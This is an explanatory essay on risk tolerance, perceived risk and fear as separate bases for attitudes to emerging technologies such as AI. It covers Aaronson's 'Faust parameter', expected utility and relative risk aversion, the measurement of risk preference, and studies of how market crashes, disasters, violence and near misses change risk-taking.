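# Personal risk tolerance and fear as a basis for attitudes toward emerging technologies

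## What risk tolerance and fear are, and how they differ from beliefs about danger

People may disagree about how to treat technologies that might do great harm for several reasons. They may hold different beliefs about how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which psychologists call perceived risk. Even when they agree about the danger, they may differ in risk tolerance, which is how much chance of harm a person will accept for a given benefit. Some may also be more afraid than others. Research on perceived risk grew out of the disputes over nuclear power that began in the 1960s, when experts called the technology safe and much of the public didn't believe them. The subject has become more important with artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the researchers building it warn that it could cause human extinction.

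### Aaronson's 2 percent

People can easily mistake a statement about risk tolerance for a statement of belief, as a misunderstanding from early 2023 shows. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, was then spending a year working on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), he asked whether the language models behind such chatbots ought to exist. He concluded that they should, and curiosity was a central part of his reason. He supposed that a model clever enough to be terrifying would also be clever enough to prove theorems that people can't, and perhaps to explain what preceded the Big Bang.

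To express how much that was worth to him, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally irreversible loss of humanity's future) that the person would accept in return for everyone learning whatever answers exist to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

That number contains no forecast. A patient who tells her surgeon "I'd go ahead if the chance of dying were under 2%" has told him something about herself and nothing about the operation. Yet some readers took the 0.02 as Aaronson's estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. He had never said so, as Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, his next post, pointed out. There he did give estimates, and he found that they depended heavily on the wording of the question:

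- For the race to build generative AI playing a central causal role in human extinction, he said around 2%.
- For an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century, he said far more than 2%, and he had thought so before AI entered the picture.
- For the same AI race playing a central role in *saving* humanity, he said about 2% again, or maybe higher.

So 2% turned up as a tolerance and then, a post later, as a belief, which can't have helped.

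The readers' mistake was understandable. If Aaronson would accept at most a 2% risk and favours going ahead, it seems he must put the risk at 2% or less. One of the first commenters on Aaronson's original essay reasoned in the opposite direction to object to his position. The commenter thought nobody could reasonably put the probability of AI doom below about 0.3, so someone with a Faust parameter of 0.02 should not favour going ahead. This commenter understood the distinction and compared his own belief about the risk with Aaronson's tolerance for it.

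The inference still has a gap. How much risk someone will accept depends on the benefit, and the Faust parameter assumes the benefit is a set of answers to great questions. AI development might bring other benefits, including, by Aaronson's own estimates, some chance of rescuing humanity from its other troubles. Someone who would accept a 2% risk for the answers might accept a 4% risk for the answers plus the rescue, so his support for going ahead isn't enough to determine his estimate of the danger.

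In *AI #2*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that he liked the idea of the Faust parameter and that his own would be, if anything, "substantially higher" than Aaronson's. He would happily agree to proceed, carefully, if the risk were under 2%, but he believed it was much larger and complained that Aaronson had given no argument for thinking it small. By their own accounts, then, Mowshowitz is more risk-tolerant than Aaronson but is the one who wants AI development to slow down, so guessing their risk tolerance from their politics on AI would get the order backwards.

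### Three things that vary separately

Fear is an emotion, and it doesn't always match either number. A nervous airline passenger may know the accident statistics and still be afraid, while a smoker may accept what his doctor says about lung cancer and feel no dread. Aaronson also treated fear separately from his probabilities. He wrote that why he wasn't more terrified was "an emotional question", and he gave it an emotional answer.

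Suppose four people consider the same new technology. They value its benefits equally, and the harm they have in mind is a catastrophe.

| | Chance of catastrophe, as they see it | Highest chance they would accept | Afraid? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 5% | No | Go ahead |
| Ben | 1% | 0.1% | Yes | Stop |
| Carla | 10% | 5% | Yes | Stop |
| Dan | 20% | 0.1% | No | Stop |

Ana and Ben think the technology is equally dangerous, but they differ in how much risk they will accept and in how they feel. Ana and Carla have the same risk tolerance, but Carla thinks the technology is ten times as dangerous as Ana does, and she is afraid of it. Ana and Dan are equally calm, but they differ in their risk tolerance and in how dangerous they think the technology is.

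An opinion poll that recorded only verdicts would group Ben, Carla and Dan together, but different evidence would change their minds. A convincing safety study that lowered Carla's estimate of the danger to 4% would change hers. It would not change Ben's, because his estimate is already lower than that. Telling Ben that the technology is safer than people say is mostly useless unless it lowers his estimate below one in a thousand.

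The verdicts in the last column come from comparing the chance of harm a person perceives with the chance they would accept. Fear is not part of that comparison, so it can change a verdict only by raising the perceived chance, lowering the acceptable chance, or making the person abandon the comparison. Which of these happens, and how often, has to be determined by experiment.

### Expected value and expected utility

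Economists have a more exact way to describe a person's attitude to risk. For example, a person might have to choose between $1,000 for certain and a coin toss that pays $2,000 on heads and nothing on tails.

The *expected value* of an option is its average payout, with each possible payout weighted by its probability. The coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $1,000, the same as the sure thing. A person who cared only about expected value would have no preference between them.

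Most people aren't like that, and the standard explanation is that they value money for what it does for them, which economists call *utility*. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, again weighted by probability. Expected utility theory holds that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, even if another option has a higher average in dollars.

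Suppose a person with $10,000 can choose between a sure gain of $1,000 and a coin toss that pays $2,000 or nothing. If her utility is linear, every extra dollar adds the same amount of utility, so we can set her utility equal to her total wealth in dollars. The sure gain gives her a utility of 11,000. The coin toss gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × 12,000 + 0.5 × 10,000, which is also 11,000. She is therefore indifferent between the two, and would be at any starting wealth.

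Now let her utility be the natural logarithm of her wealth. The sure thing gives ln(11,000) ≈ 9.3057 and the coin toss gives 0.5 × ln(12,000) + 0.5 × ln(10,000) ≈ 9.3015, so she slightly prefers the sure thing. This is because the logarithm is *concave*, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The coin toss risks the first extra thousand dollars, which adds about 0.095 to her utility, for an even chance at the second, which adds only about 0.087.

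Economists can measure her reluctance in dollars by finding her certainty equivalent, the sure sum she would value exactly as much as the coin toss. Hers is $954, so she would give up $46 of expected value to avoid the toss. If she had started with only $1,000, the figure would be $732, and with $100,000 it would be $995. The same utility function can make a person look timid when she is poor and almost indifferent to risk when she is rich, so one can learn little about her from a single choice over money without knowing her wealth.

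### What γ measures

The logarithm is one member of a family of utility functions that economists use constantly. In this family *relative risk aversion*, written γ (gamma), is constant. With c for a person's consumption, meaning what she has to live on, the formula is:

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ) when γ is not 1

u(c) = ln(c) when γ = 1

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to a person. If her consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth 1/2^γ of what it was worth before, which is all of its old value at γ = 0 (the linear case), half at γ = 1, a quarter at γ = 2 and an eighth at γ = 3. The measure is called "relative" because a person with a given γ would give up the same *share* of her consumption to avoid a bet on a tenth of it, whether she were rich or poor.

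Putting the $10,000 of starting wealth back in, with wealth standing in for consumption, the coin toss comes out like this:

| γ | Sure sum as good as the coin toss |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $954 |
| 2 | $909 |
| 3 | $864 |

These differences look modest because the lottery is small next to her wealth. They grow enormous when the prize is enormous. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where he uses γ to ask how much extinction risk a society should run for the sake of AI-driven growth, stresses what happens at the top of the curve. When γ is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption can't lift a person above it. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and utility climbs for ever, if slowly. (Jones also adds a constant to the formula. He needs it in order to compare being alive with being dead, and it makes no difference to a choice between sums of money.)

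γ describes how a person values having more, not how cautious they are in general. A mountaineer may have a high γ and still be careless about his physical safety. γ also has nothing to do with emotion. A computer program, which no one would call afraid, would turn down the coin toss every time if it ranked options by the logarithm of wealth.

Choices also depend on how likely people think each outcome is, which makes it hard to infer risk tolerance from choices alone. The woman with logarithmic utility turns down a fair coin toss, but she would accept it if she thought the chance of heads was just over 52%. A man with linear utility who thought the chance was 49% would take the $1,000 instead. An onlooker who assumed that both believed the coin was fair would wrongly conclude that she was more tolerant of risk than he was. A difference of two or three percentage points in belief is enough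 here to outweigh the difference in their attitudes to risk. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so people's stated positions on AI are a poor guide to their risk tolerance.

### What a Faust parameter of 0.02 implies

The same arithmetic shows how much Aaronson must value having all the answers, if he is an expected-utility maximiser. If an existential catastrophe scores 0, the world as it stands scores 1, and a world with all the answers scores V, he should accept a probability p of catastrophe as long as (1 − p) × V is at least 1. If 0.02 is the most he would accept, then V = 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so he values a world with all the answers about 2% more than the world as it stands. Someone with a Faust parameter of 0.2 would have to value it 25% more.

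The Faust parameter therefore doesn't measure risk tolerance alone. It combines how much a person wants the prize with how the person treats risk, and a single number can't separate the two. A person with no curiosity would set V at 1 and have a Faust parameter of zero, even if he bet his house at poker every weekend. The calculation also assumes that the world is currently safe, which Aaronson doesn't believe, so the 0.02 is best read as risk on top of whatever humanity already faces. His wording in the blog post, "might be as high as", suggests that he was guessing about himself, so the figure isn't reliable to the second decimal place.

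### Temperament or evidence?

Because risk tolerance is distinct from beliefs about danger, the two sides of the debate over AI may be divided by temperament rather than evidence. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about AI safety, asked in 2023 whether this was the case, but the handful of replies he received don't settle the question.

The suspicion has two versions, which need different tests. In the first, cautious and bold people agree on the odds but disagree about what odds are acceptable, as Ana and Ben do. In the second, temperament affects the estimate of the odds, so an anxious person reaches a higher probability from the same evidence and sincerely believes the evidence supports it. Aaronson and Zvi fit neither version very well, since the bolder of the two gives the higher probability, but they are only two people, and both were describing themselves. A real test needs a measure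 of each person's risk tolerance that doesn't depend on what the person thinks about AI.

One question is how people acquire their attitudes to danger and how far those attitudes shape their views of a new technology. Another is how much authority those attitudes should have over policies that apply to everyone. Answering the first would not settle the second. Even if most opposition to a technology came from fear, a government would still have to decide whether frightened citizens were mistaken or had noticed a real danger, and whether they had a right to be heeded either way.

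## How a person's risk tolerance is measured

Researchers can measure risk tolerance without asking about AI, using dozens of measures of three main kinds: choices between lotteries, games in which people take risks on a screen, and questionnaires. Economists have tended to favour lotteries and games, because they distrust what people say about themselves and think only choices with money at stake show what a person wants. Psychologists have been more willing to use questionnaires. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because the same person can appear bold on one and cautious on another.

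### Lotteries

A common format is the multiple price list, a table in which the respondent chooses between a gamble and a safer option in each row. For example, the gamble might always be a coin toss for $2,000 or nothing, while the alternative is a sure sum that rises by $50 a row. Most people take the toss in the early rows and then switch to the sure sum, and the row where they switch is their score. Someone who turns down $900 but takes $950 values the toss at between those two amounts.

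To calculate γ from this switch, the researcher has to assume how much wealth she has. The same switch implies a γ between about 1.1 and 2.2 if she has $10,000, but between about 0.2 and 0.4 if she has $1,000. Many researchers avoid the problem by reporting only the percentage of risky choices, or the expected value a person gives up to avoid the gamble.

Wording and framing also affect the results. Participants in *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* were on average risk-averse when they stood to gain money and about neutral when they stood to lose it. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, point out that people's risk attitudes look more extreme when they are asked what sure sum would match a gamble than when they are asked what chance of winning would match a sure sum.

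A major advantage of lotteries is that the researcher states the odds, so two people who choose differently probably don't disagree about them. Their choices therefore come close to measuring risk tolerance, but only for money, and usually for small amounts.

### Balloons, cards and traffic

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the respondent presses a key to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds a little money to a pot, but any pump may burst the balloon and empty the pot. She can stop and bank the money at any time. Her score is the number of pumps.

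Other tasks work similarly. In the Columbia Card Task, people turn over cards that mostly win points, knowing that a losing card will end the round, and the score is how many cards they turn over. In a traffic task, people watch driving scenes and respond when they think a manoeuvre has become too dangerous, and the score is how long they wait.

These games feel more like real risk-taking than a table of lotteries does, but the balloon game lacks the lottery's advantage of stated odds. Respondents aren't told how likely the balloon is to burst, so a timid person who thinks the balloons are tough may pump more than a bold person who thinks they are flimsy.

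### Asking people

The simplest questionnaire has one question: are you generally willing to take risks, or do you try to avoid them? The respondent's score is the number they pick on an eleven-point scale. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) analyzes the answers of about 22,000 people in Germany. Women and older people said they were less willing to take risks, and taller people said they were more willing.

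Survey answers about risk might not reflect what people do when money is at stake, so Dohmen and colleagues also visited a representative group at home and offered them lotteries for real money. The lottery choices supported the validity of the general risk question. The researchers then compared how well several measures accounted for risky behaviour, such as holding stocks, choice of occupation and smoking, and the general question did best overall.

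The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) asks about particular activities instead. Weber and colleagues developed it with American undergraduates, and Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, shortened it to the 30 activities that researchers use now. There are six in each of five domains:

- **Financial:** for example, betting a day's income at the horse races.
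- **Health and safety:** riding a motorcycle without a helmet.
- **Recreational:** bungee jumping off a tall bridge.
- **Ethical:** passing off somebody else's work as your own.
- **Social:** disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue.

The respondent rates how likely she would be to do each activity, from 1 to 7. Adding up the ratings in each of the five domains gives five scores, each from 6 to 42. She can also rate how risky each activity seems, so researchers can study her perceived risk separately from her behaviour.

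Some questionnaires ask for a count, such as how many cigarettes a person smokes a day. Researchers call these frequency measures.

### How well the measures agree

If all these instruments measured the same thing, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* by giving 39 measures to 1,507 healthy young adults in Basel and Berlin, each of whom spent a whole day on them. There were 22 self-report scores, eight frequency scores and nine behavioural scores. The researchers counted both lotteries and games as behavioural measures.

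The behavioural measures barely correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.08. At that level, someone who is above average on one task has only about a 52 or 53% chance of being above average on another. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their average standing across the behavioural tasks, the ranking looked almost random. The behavioural measures correlated even less with self-report, at 0.06.

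This can be consistent with the finding that lottery choices validated the general question, because a large sample can establish that a link exists even when the link is weak. Frey and colleagues note that the statistically significant links in earlier studies, including the one by Dohmen's group, were typically small.

Small stakes may explain why the behavioural tasks agreed less well with one another than the questionnaires did. Participants began with a bonus of 10 euros or 15 Swiss francs, which their choices could at most double or wipe out, and people may not show their real attitude to risk over 10 euros. Frey and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but point out that the questionnaires involved no money at all. The tasks may also call on different skills and strategies. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp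 and Hertwig (2023) found small positive links between cognitive ability and self-reported risk tolerance. For behavioural tasks, they found no link on average, but the results varied widely from one task to the next.

The behavioural tasks also gave less stable results than the self-reports. When 109 of the Berlin participants repeated the measures six months later, their self-report scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with their earlier ones, compared with 0.46 for their behavioural scores.

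A much larger analysis has since found the same broad pattern. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. (The two teams aren't fully independent, since the psychologist Rui Mata belonged to both.)

| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
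| Agreement among self-report measures | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Agreement among behavioural measures | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Agreement between self-report and behavioural measures | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
| Reliability of self-report measures | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reliability of behavioural measures | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The reliability figures aren't strictly comparable, because Frey and colleagues report a six-month retest correlation while Bagaïni and colleagues estimate the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Agreement within each kind of measure was better in the larger analysis, but agreement between self-report and behaviour was still very poor. Because noisy measures can't correlate strongly with anything, Bagaïni and colleagues tested whether noise explained the poor agreement. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.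 Whether the two measures were of the same kind and covered the same domain mattered far more.

### Bold in one domain, cautious in another

Even on a single questionnaire, the same person can score as both bold and cautious. For one study, Weber and colleagues selected 116 students who ranged from very cautious to very adventurous. They classed a student as risk-averse in a domain for scoring well below the group average, and risk-seeking for scoring well above it. No student was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four were risk-seeking in all five.

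There are two ways to explain a climber who keeps all her savings in the bank. She may enjoy danger on a mountain and hate it in a portfolio. Or she may dislike danger everywhere but think that climbing, with her training and her ropes, isn't very dangerous. To tell these apart, Weber and colleagues used a simple model of how much a person favours an activity X:

Preference(X) = a × Expected benefit(X) + b × Perceived risk(X) + c

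The number b measures a person's attitude to the risk she perceives. The riskier she thinks an activity is, the less likely she is to do it if b is negative, and the more likely if b is positive. The researchers estimated b separately for each student in each domain, from that student's ratings of ten activities.

For 113 of the 116 students, b was negative or indistinguishable from zero in every domain, so hardly anyone was attracted to danger itself. Many students said they would do risky things, but they mostly thought those things were not very risky or expected a lot from them. Weber and colleagues cite a similar finding that entrepreneurs differed from other managers in being too optimistic about the risks, not in liking risk more.

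Blais and Weber got similar results from 359 English- and French-speaking adults. Differences between domains within the same person accounted for 87% of the variation in risk-taking scores, and differences between people for only 13%. Taking perceived risk into account reduced the within-person variation by 59%.

The 87% figure overstates how inconsistent people are, though. Nearly everyone is more willing to disagree with the boss than to steal a colleague's work, and this counts as variation within each person even if everyone ranks the activities identically. Blais and Weber attributed about half of the within-person variation to differences between domains that the whole sample shared. With those shared differences removed, a rough recalculation from their published figures attributes about a third of the remaining variation to differences between individuals. The 59% figure has a similar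 problem, because people in general rated the social activities as the least risky and said they were most likely to do them.

People may call an activity safe *because* they like it. The students in the 2002 study tended to rate the activities with the greatest benefits as the least risky, although most real risks don't work that way, and Blais and Weber warn against reading their own correlations as cause and effect. Also, although b was rarely positive, its size in one domain did not predict its size in another. A student who was strongly put off by perceived danger in money matters was not especially likely to be put off by it in sport. Each estimate of b relied on only ten activities per domain, so a weak pattern may have gone unnoticed, but the finding doesn't support the idea that each person has a single level of risk tolerance that applies everywhere.

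### From mountains and money to technology

A person who climbs mountains or gambles does not necessarily tolerate technological danger. She may feel in control on a mountain but think that nobody can control the technology. Blais and Weber mention a study of people recruited for their recreational risk-taking, such as bungee jumpers, which found that they could be quite risk-averse about money. Their recreational risk-taking does not imply that they are relaxed about nuclear power either.

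Researchers also can't assume that the nearest existing domain is an adequate substitute for a missing one. *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of 344 Americans, added medical risks to the scale. Scores for medical risks correlated poorly with scores for health and safety, even though the two subjects seem almost the same. Technological catastrophe is much further from any of the five original domains. None of the original 30 activities involves a new technology that might harm a whole population, and most of them mainly endanger the person choosing or people close to her.

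Money lotteries are a reasonable way to estimate γ, but if a woman turns down a coin toss for $2,000, we still don't know what chance of death she would accept for herself, let alone for everyone else.

### A general trait, but a modest one

Some people are generally more cautious than others. Frey and colleagues also looked for a general factor of risk preference, which they call R, much as psychologists look for general intelligence behind scores on many different tests. Their statistical model divided the variation in the 39 measures among R, seven narrower factors (such as health, driving and recreation) and unexplained variation.

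R did exist, and it accounted for 61% of the variation that the model explained. The model explained only 31% of the total variation, so R accounted for about 19% of the total. R was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions six months apart. It accounted for a substantial share of the variation in several self-report and frequency measures, and almost none in the behavioural ones.

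The measures behind R all rely on what people say about themselves, so R could be only a stable self-image. Frey and colleagues respond with evidence from research on impulsivity, a related trait. People's descriptions of their own impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who know them, while behavioural tasks correlate with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Self-reports of impulsivity and self-control also predict outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks do. This is good evidence that self-reports contain real information, although Bagaïni and colleagues still doubt that the various measures capture one coherent thing.

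Researchers studying attitudes to AI can use the general question as a convenient stand-in for R, with which it correlates at 0.57. A lottery or game is more likely to miss a real correlation. If its reliability is only 0.25, as in the larger analysis, the observed correlation will be at most half the true one. A true correlation of 0.3 between caution and opposition to AI would appear as 0.15 or less, which a small study could easily miss. With a self-report measure whose reliability is 0.61, it could appear as high as 0.23. However, the general question doesn't fix the odds as a lottery does. Someone who calls herself a risk-taker may simply think that most things are safe, and may welcome AI for the same reason.

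## How living through danger changes willingness to accept risk

People's general willingness to take risks hardly changes over six ordinary months, but a market crash, an earthquake or a war might change it. Standard economic models assume that a person's attitude to risk is fixed, and that people judge how risky something is from the whole historical record, giving no extra weight to the part they lived through. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) tests these assumptions. The title refers to Americans who lived through the Great Depression of the 1930s and supposedly avoided the stock market ever after.

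### Investors who lived through bad markets

Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007. For each household, they took the stock market's inflation-adjusted return in every year since the head of the household was born, and combined these returns into a weighted average. The weight on the return from k years ago was:

(age − k)^λ / the sum of (age − j)^λ for every j from 1 to age − 1

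If λ (lambda) is 0, every year counts equally. If λ is 1, the weights decline in a straight line back to the year of birth, so a 30-year-old gives last year's return about 6.7% of the total weight and the earliest return about 0.2%. A higher λ gives recent years even more weight. The researchers estimated the λ that best predicted who owned shares, which Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, puts at about 1.3. At that value, recent years count most, but returns from decades ago still have some weight.

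The effect was large. On average, 34% of the sample owned shares. Someone whose lifetime experience of the market was among the best (at the 90th percentile) was about 10 percentage points more likely to own them than someone whose experience was among the worst (at the 10th).

In 2008, the American market lost about 36% after inflation. Malmendier and Nagel calculated that, other things being equal, this should reduce stock ownership among 30-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, from about 20%. For 60-year-olds they predicted a drop of about 3 points, because one year is a smaller part of a longer life. The effect should also fade, since by their estimates 2008 makes up 6.7% of a 30-year-old's weighted experience in 2009, but 3.8% when she is 40 and 1.7% when she is 60.

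The researchers controlled for both age and calendar year, because older people may be more cautious than younger ones and share ownership may rise among all ages in good times. The remaining evidence comes from how the gap between generations changed over time. In the 1960s, older Americans still remembered the Depression, while the young had mostly known good markets. By the early 1980s, young people had seen bad markets for much of their lives, and they were now less likely to own shares relative to their elders.

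The measure of experience is crude, because it counts people as having lived through a crash even if they never owned a share and were in nursery school at the time. Malmendier and Nagel nevertheless found that experience of the stock market predicted ownership of shares but not bonds, and the reverse was true for experience of the bond market. Wealth doesn't easily explain this pattern, because people who had merely become richer would presumably have bought more of both.

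After living through a bad market, an investor may avoid shares because she has become less willing to bear a given risk, or because she now expects shares to do badly. Malmendier and Nagel acknowledge that both share ownership and answers to their survey question about willingness to take financial risk reflect a mixture of the two. Direct evidence shows that expectations change. According to Malmendier, investors whose experienced returns were one percentage point higher expected returns over the next year to be 0.5 to 0.6 points higher. Risk tolerance might have changed as well, but the data can't establish that it did.

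Malmendier thinks the distinction between beliefs and preferences matters less than economists tend to suppose, partly because different combinations of the two can produce the same market prices. That may be a good reason for someone who studies prices not to worry about it, but the distinction matters more to someone who wants to change an investor's mind, because evidence about future returns is relevant to her beliefs but not to her risk tolerance. Even so, beliefs that come from experience may be hard to change. Experience affected graduates and people with more savings about as much as anyone else, and Malmendier reports that even American central bankers tilt their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they have lived through.

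### Floods, earthquakes and war

Disasters should give a cleaner test, because researchers can offer survivors lotteries with known odds. In 2008, Cameron and Shah offered such lotteries to about 1,550 people in 120 villages in East Java, Indonesia (*Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, 2013). Each person chose one of six gambles, each decided by a fifty-fifty draw between a blue and a yellow marble. The safest paid about a day's wage whichever marble was drawn, and the riskiest could pay four days' wages.

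About 17% of players chose one of the two riskiest gambles. Living in a village where a flood or earthquake had struck in the previous three years reduced that chance by 7 percentage points, or 41% of the average. These disasters had damaged property but killed no one in the villages. The unusually destructive disasters of 2005 had a larger effect than more recent ones.

Cameron and Shah give several reasons to doubt that cautious people just happened to live in the villages that flood. People in villages with and without a recent disaster were similar in age, education and wealth. Disasters didn't seem to drive bolder residents away either, since in a separate survey of rural Indonesia 16.2% of people moved in the years after a disaster, compared with 16.7% elsewhere. The researchers also found more caution closer to the epicentres of large earthquakes, which nobody can predict. The evidence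 is limited, however, because only about a tenth of the villages had suffered a recent disaster, so the main comparison depends on roughly a dozen places.

Villagers who had recently been through a disaster also overestimated the probability of another one within the year. The odds in a game with marbles have nothing to do with floods, but Cameron and Shah explain the effect of these beliefs on the game by *background risk*, a danger that a person faces whatever she chooses in the game.

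The woman with $10,000 and logarithmic utility values a coin toss for $2,000 or nothing at $954. If she comes to believe there is a 10% chance that a flood will destroy $8,000 of her wealth, the toss is worth only $917 to her. If a recent flood has convinced her that the chance of another is 50%, it is worth $854. Her utility function and the coin haven't changed. She is more cautious because she thinks she may soon be poor, when missing out on the $2,000 would hurt more. So even when researchers use a lottery with stated odds, they can mistake a change in perceived risk for a change in risk tolerance.

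Changed beliefs may not explain the whole effect. In a 2012 version of the paper, Cameron and Shah attributed some of it to lost income and said they couldn't rule out a fundamental change in preferences.

In Japan, the effect went the other way. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2018) used nationally representative surveys of the same people before and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake. One question asked how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen. Men who had experienced the earthquake at greater intensity were more risk-tolerant a year later, and the effect was almost as large after five years. In a 2015 draft, Hanaoka and colleagues reported that men accounted for all of the results, and that these men also gambled and drank more.

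Research on war is harder to place on a scale from cautious to bold. In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) ran lottery experiments in Afghanistan and compared the choices with military records of where violence had occurred. They also had participants recall fear, using an established method from psychology. Under expected utility theory, raising the chance of a prize from 98% to 99% is worth exactly as much as raising it from 99% to 100%. Participants instead placed extra value on certainty, and this preference was stronger when exposure to violence was combined with recalling fear.

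Vieider (2018), in a comment on *Violence and Risk Preference*, argued that random answers could have produced the apparent preference for certainty. People who pick rows on a price list at random will, on average, switch near the middle, which can look like a preference depending on the list's layout. Vieider designed new lists to separate the two explanations, and his results favoured random choice. If he is right, violence and fearful memories may have made some people's answers more erratic rather than more cautious. The Javanese villagers who had lived through disasters were also no more likely than others to choose the one gamble without any risk, which is weak evidence against a general preference for certainty after trauma.

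Violence after an election in Kenya interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people, so some answered before the violence and others after. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* reports that the violence sharply increased risk aversion in hypothetical lotteries.

| | Event | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron and Shah | Floods and earthquakes in Indonesia | Different villages, after the disasters | More cautious |
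| Hanaoka and colleagues | 2011 earthquake in Japan | The same people, before and after | Men bolder |
| Callen and colleagues | War in Afghanistan | People with different exposure to violence, with and without fearful recollection | Stronger preference for certainty, which Vieider disputes |
| *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* | Post-election violence in Kenya | Young people whose survey date fell before or after the violence | More cautious |

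### Why the disaster studies conflict

Differences in design might explain some of the conflict. In a 2014 draft, Hanaoka and colleagues pointed out that studies with data only from after a disaster can mistake differences between people for effects of the disaster. The Japanese study avoids this by following the same people, so its result deserves extra weight even though it stands alone in the table. But design can't explain the whole conflict, because the Kenyan study compared people by when they answered the survey, not by where they had chosen to live, and it found more caution.

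Sex may also matter. The Japanese effect appeared only in men, and women were over-represented in the Javanese sample because they were more often at home when the researchers called. This would help explain why only the Japanese study found people more willing to take risks, but it doesn't explain why the Javanese became more cautious.

Another possibility is that disasters affect people in several ways at once, by destroying savings, raising estimates of future danger, and leaving people angry, frightened or reckless. Cameron and Shah mention a study that found people who had fled Hurricane Katrina, in the United States, unusually willing to take risks and attributed this to their emotional state shortly afterwards. Poverty and the expectation of another flood would make people less willing, and which effects are stronger could differ from place to place. A passing emotion is a poor explanation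 for the change in Japan, though, because that change lasted five years. This account could also fit almost any result, so testing it would require a study that measures income, beliefs and emotions in the same people before and after a disaster.

Lottery measures also tend to be noisy, so some of the disagreement may be chance. It seems that living through danger can change risk-taking for years, but that knowing someone has lived through a disaster isn't yet enough to predict whether they will take more risks or fewer.

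### Learning the odds from a description or from experience

Most people have not lived through the disaster in question, but years without one are also experience of the risk. Psychologists distinguish between learning odds from a description, such as a leaflet that gives the chance of a side effect, and learning them from experience, such as years of taking the drug. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). People who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight, while those who had to discover the odds by sampling outcomes chose as if they gave them too little.

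Small samples can produce much of this gap, even if everyone remembers perfectly. Suppose a valley has a 1% chance of flooding each year, independently of other years. If 100 people each live in a different such valley for 20 years, about 82 of them will see no flood in that time, because 0.99^20 is about 0.82. If they judge by experience alone, they will think floods don't happen. The other 18 will have seen at least one flood in 20 years, which suggests a yearly chance of 5% or more.

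The average across all 100 people is correct, but none of them has an accurate personal record. Most underestimate the danger, and a minority overestimate it by a factor of at least five. This is also consistent with Cameron and Shah's research in Java, which might seem to contradict it. The villagers who exaggerated the chance of a disaster had recently been through one, like the 18, and were a small minority of the sample.

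Personal experience is an even less reliable guide to rare floods if people weight it as investors weight past market returns, because older floods then count for less than recent ones. If λ, the parameter for how heavily recent years count, is 1.3, a 60-year-old's weighted average of 59 years of returns is only about as reliable as a plain average of 40 years. Someone would need to watch the valley for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a single flood.

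The 82 people do have some evidence that their valleys are safe, but it is weak. Suppose one of them initially thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The probability of twenty years without a flood is 82% in the first case and 98% in the second, so after twenty such years she should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only about 55%. She has learned very little about which figure is right, though she could have found out quickly from a good geological report.

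### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments that escaping harm by luck made people bolder, apparently because they counted the near miss as a success.

The boldness isn't completely unreasonable. For example, the manager of a chemical plant might think the yearly chance of a pipe leak is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and the chance that a leak causes an explosion is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Averaging the possibilities, she puts the chance of a leak this year at 5.5% and the chance that it causes an explosion at 30%, which makes the chance of an explosion about 1.7%.

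Then a pipe leaks and nothing explodes. This is some evidence that leaks are fairly harmless, so she should lower her estimate of the chance that a leak causes an explosion from 30% to about 24%. But it is also evidence that leaks are common, so she should raise her estimate of the chance of a leak in the coming year from 5.5% to about 9.2%. Multiplying the new estimates gives about a 2.2% chance of an explosion in the coming year, up from 1.65%. She should therefore be more worried than she was before the leak, even though no one was hurt.

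What she should have learned from the leak depends on what she already knew. If she had been certain that the pipes leaked about once in ten years, she would have learned nothing new about the pipes, and the lack of an explosion would have been mildly reassuring. If she had also known the exact odds of a leak causing an explosion, she would have had nothing to learn. But if she hadn't known how often the pipes leaked, it would have been a mistake to consider only that nothing exploded.

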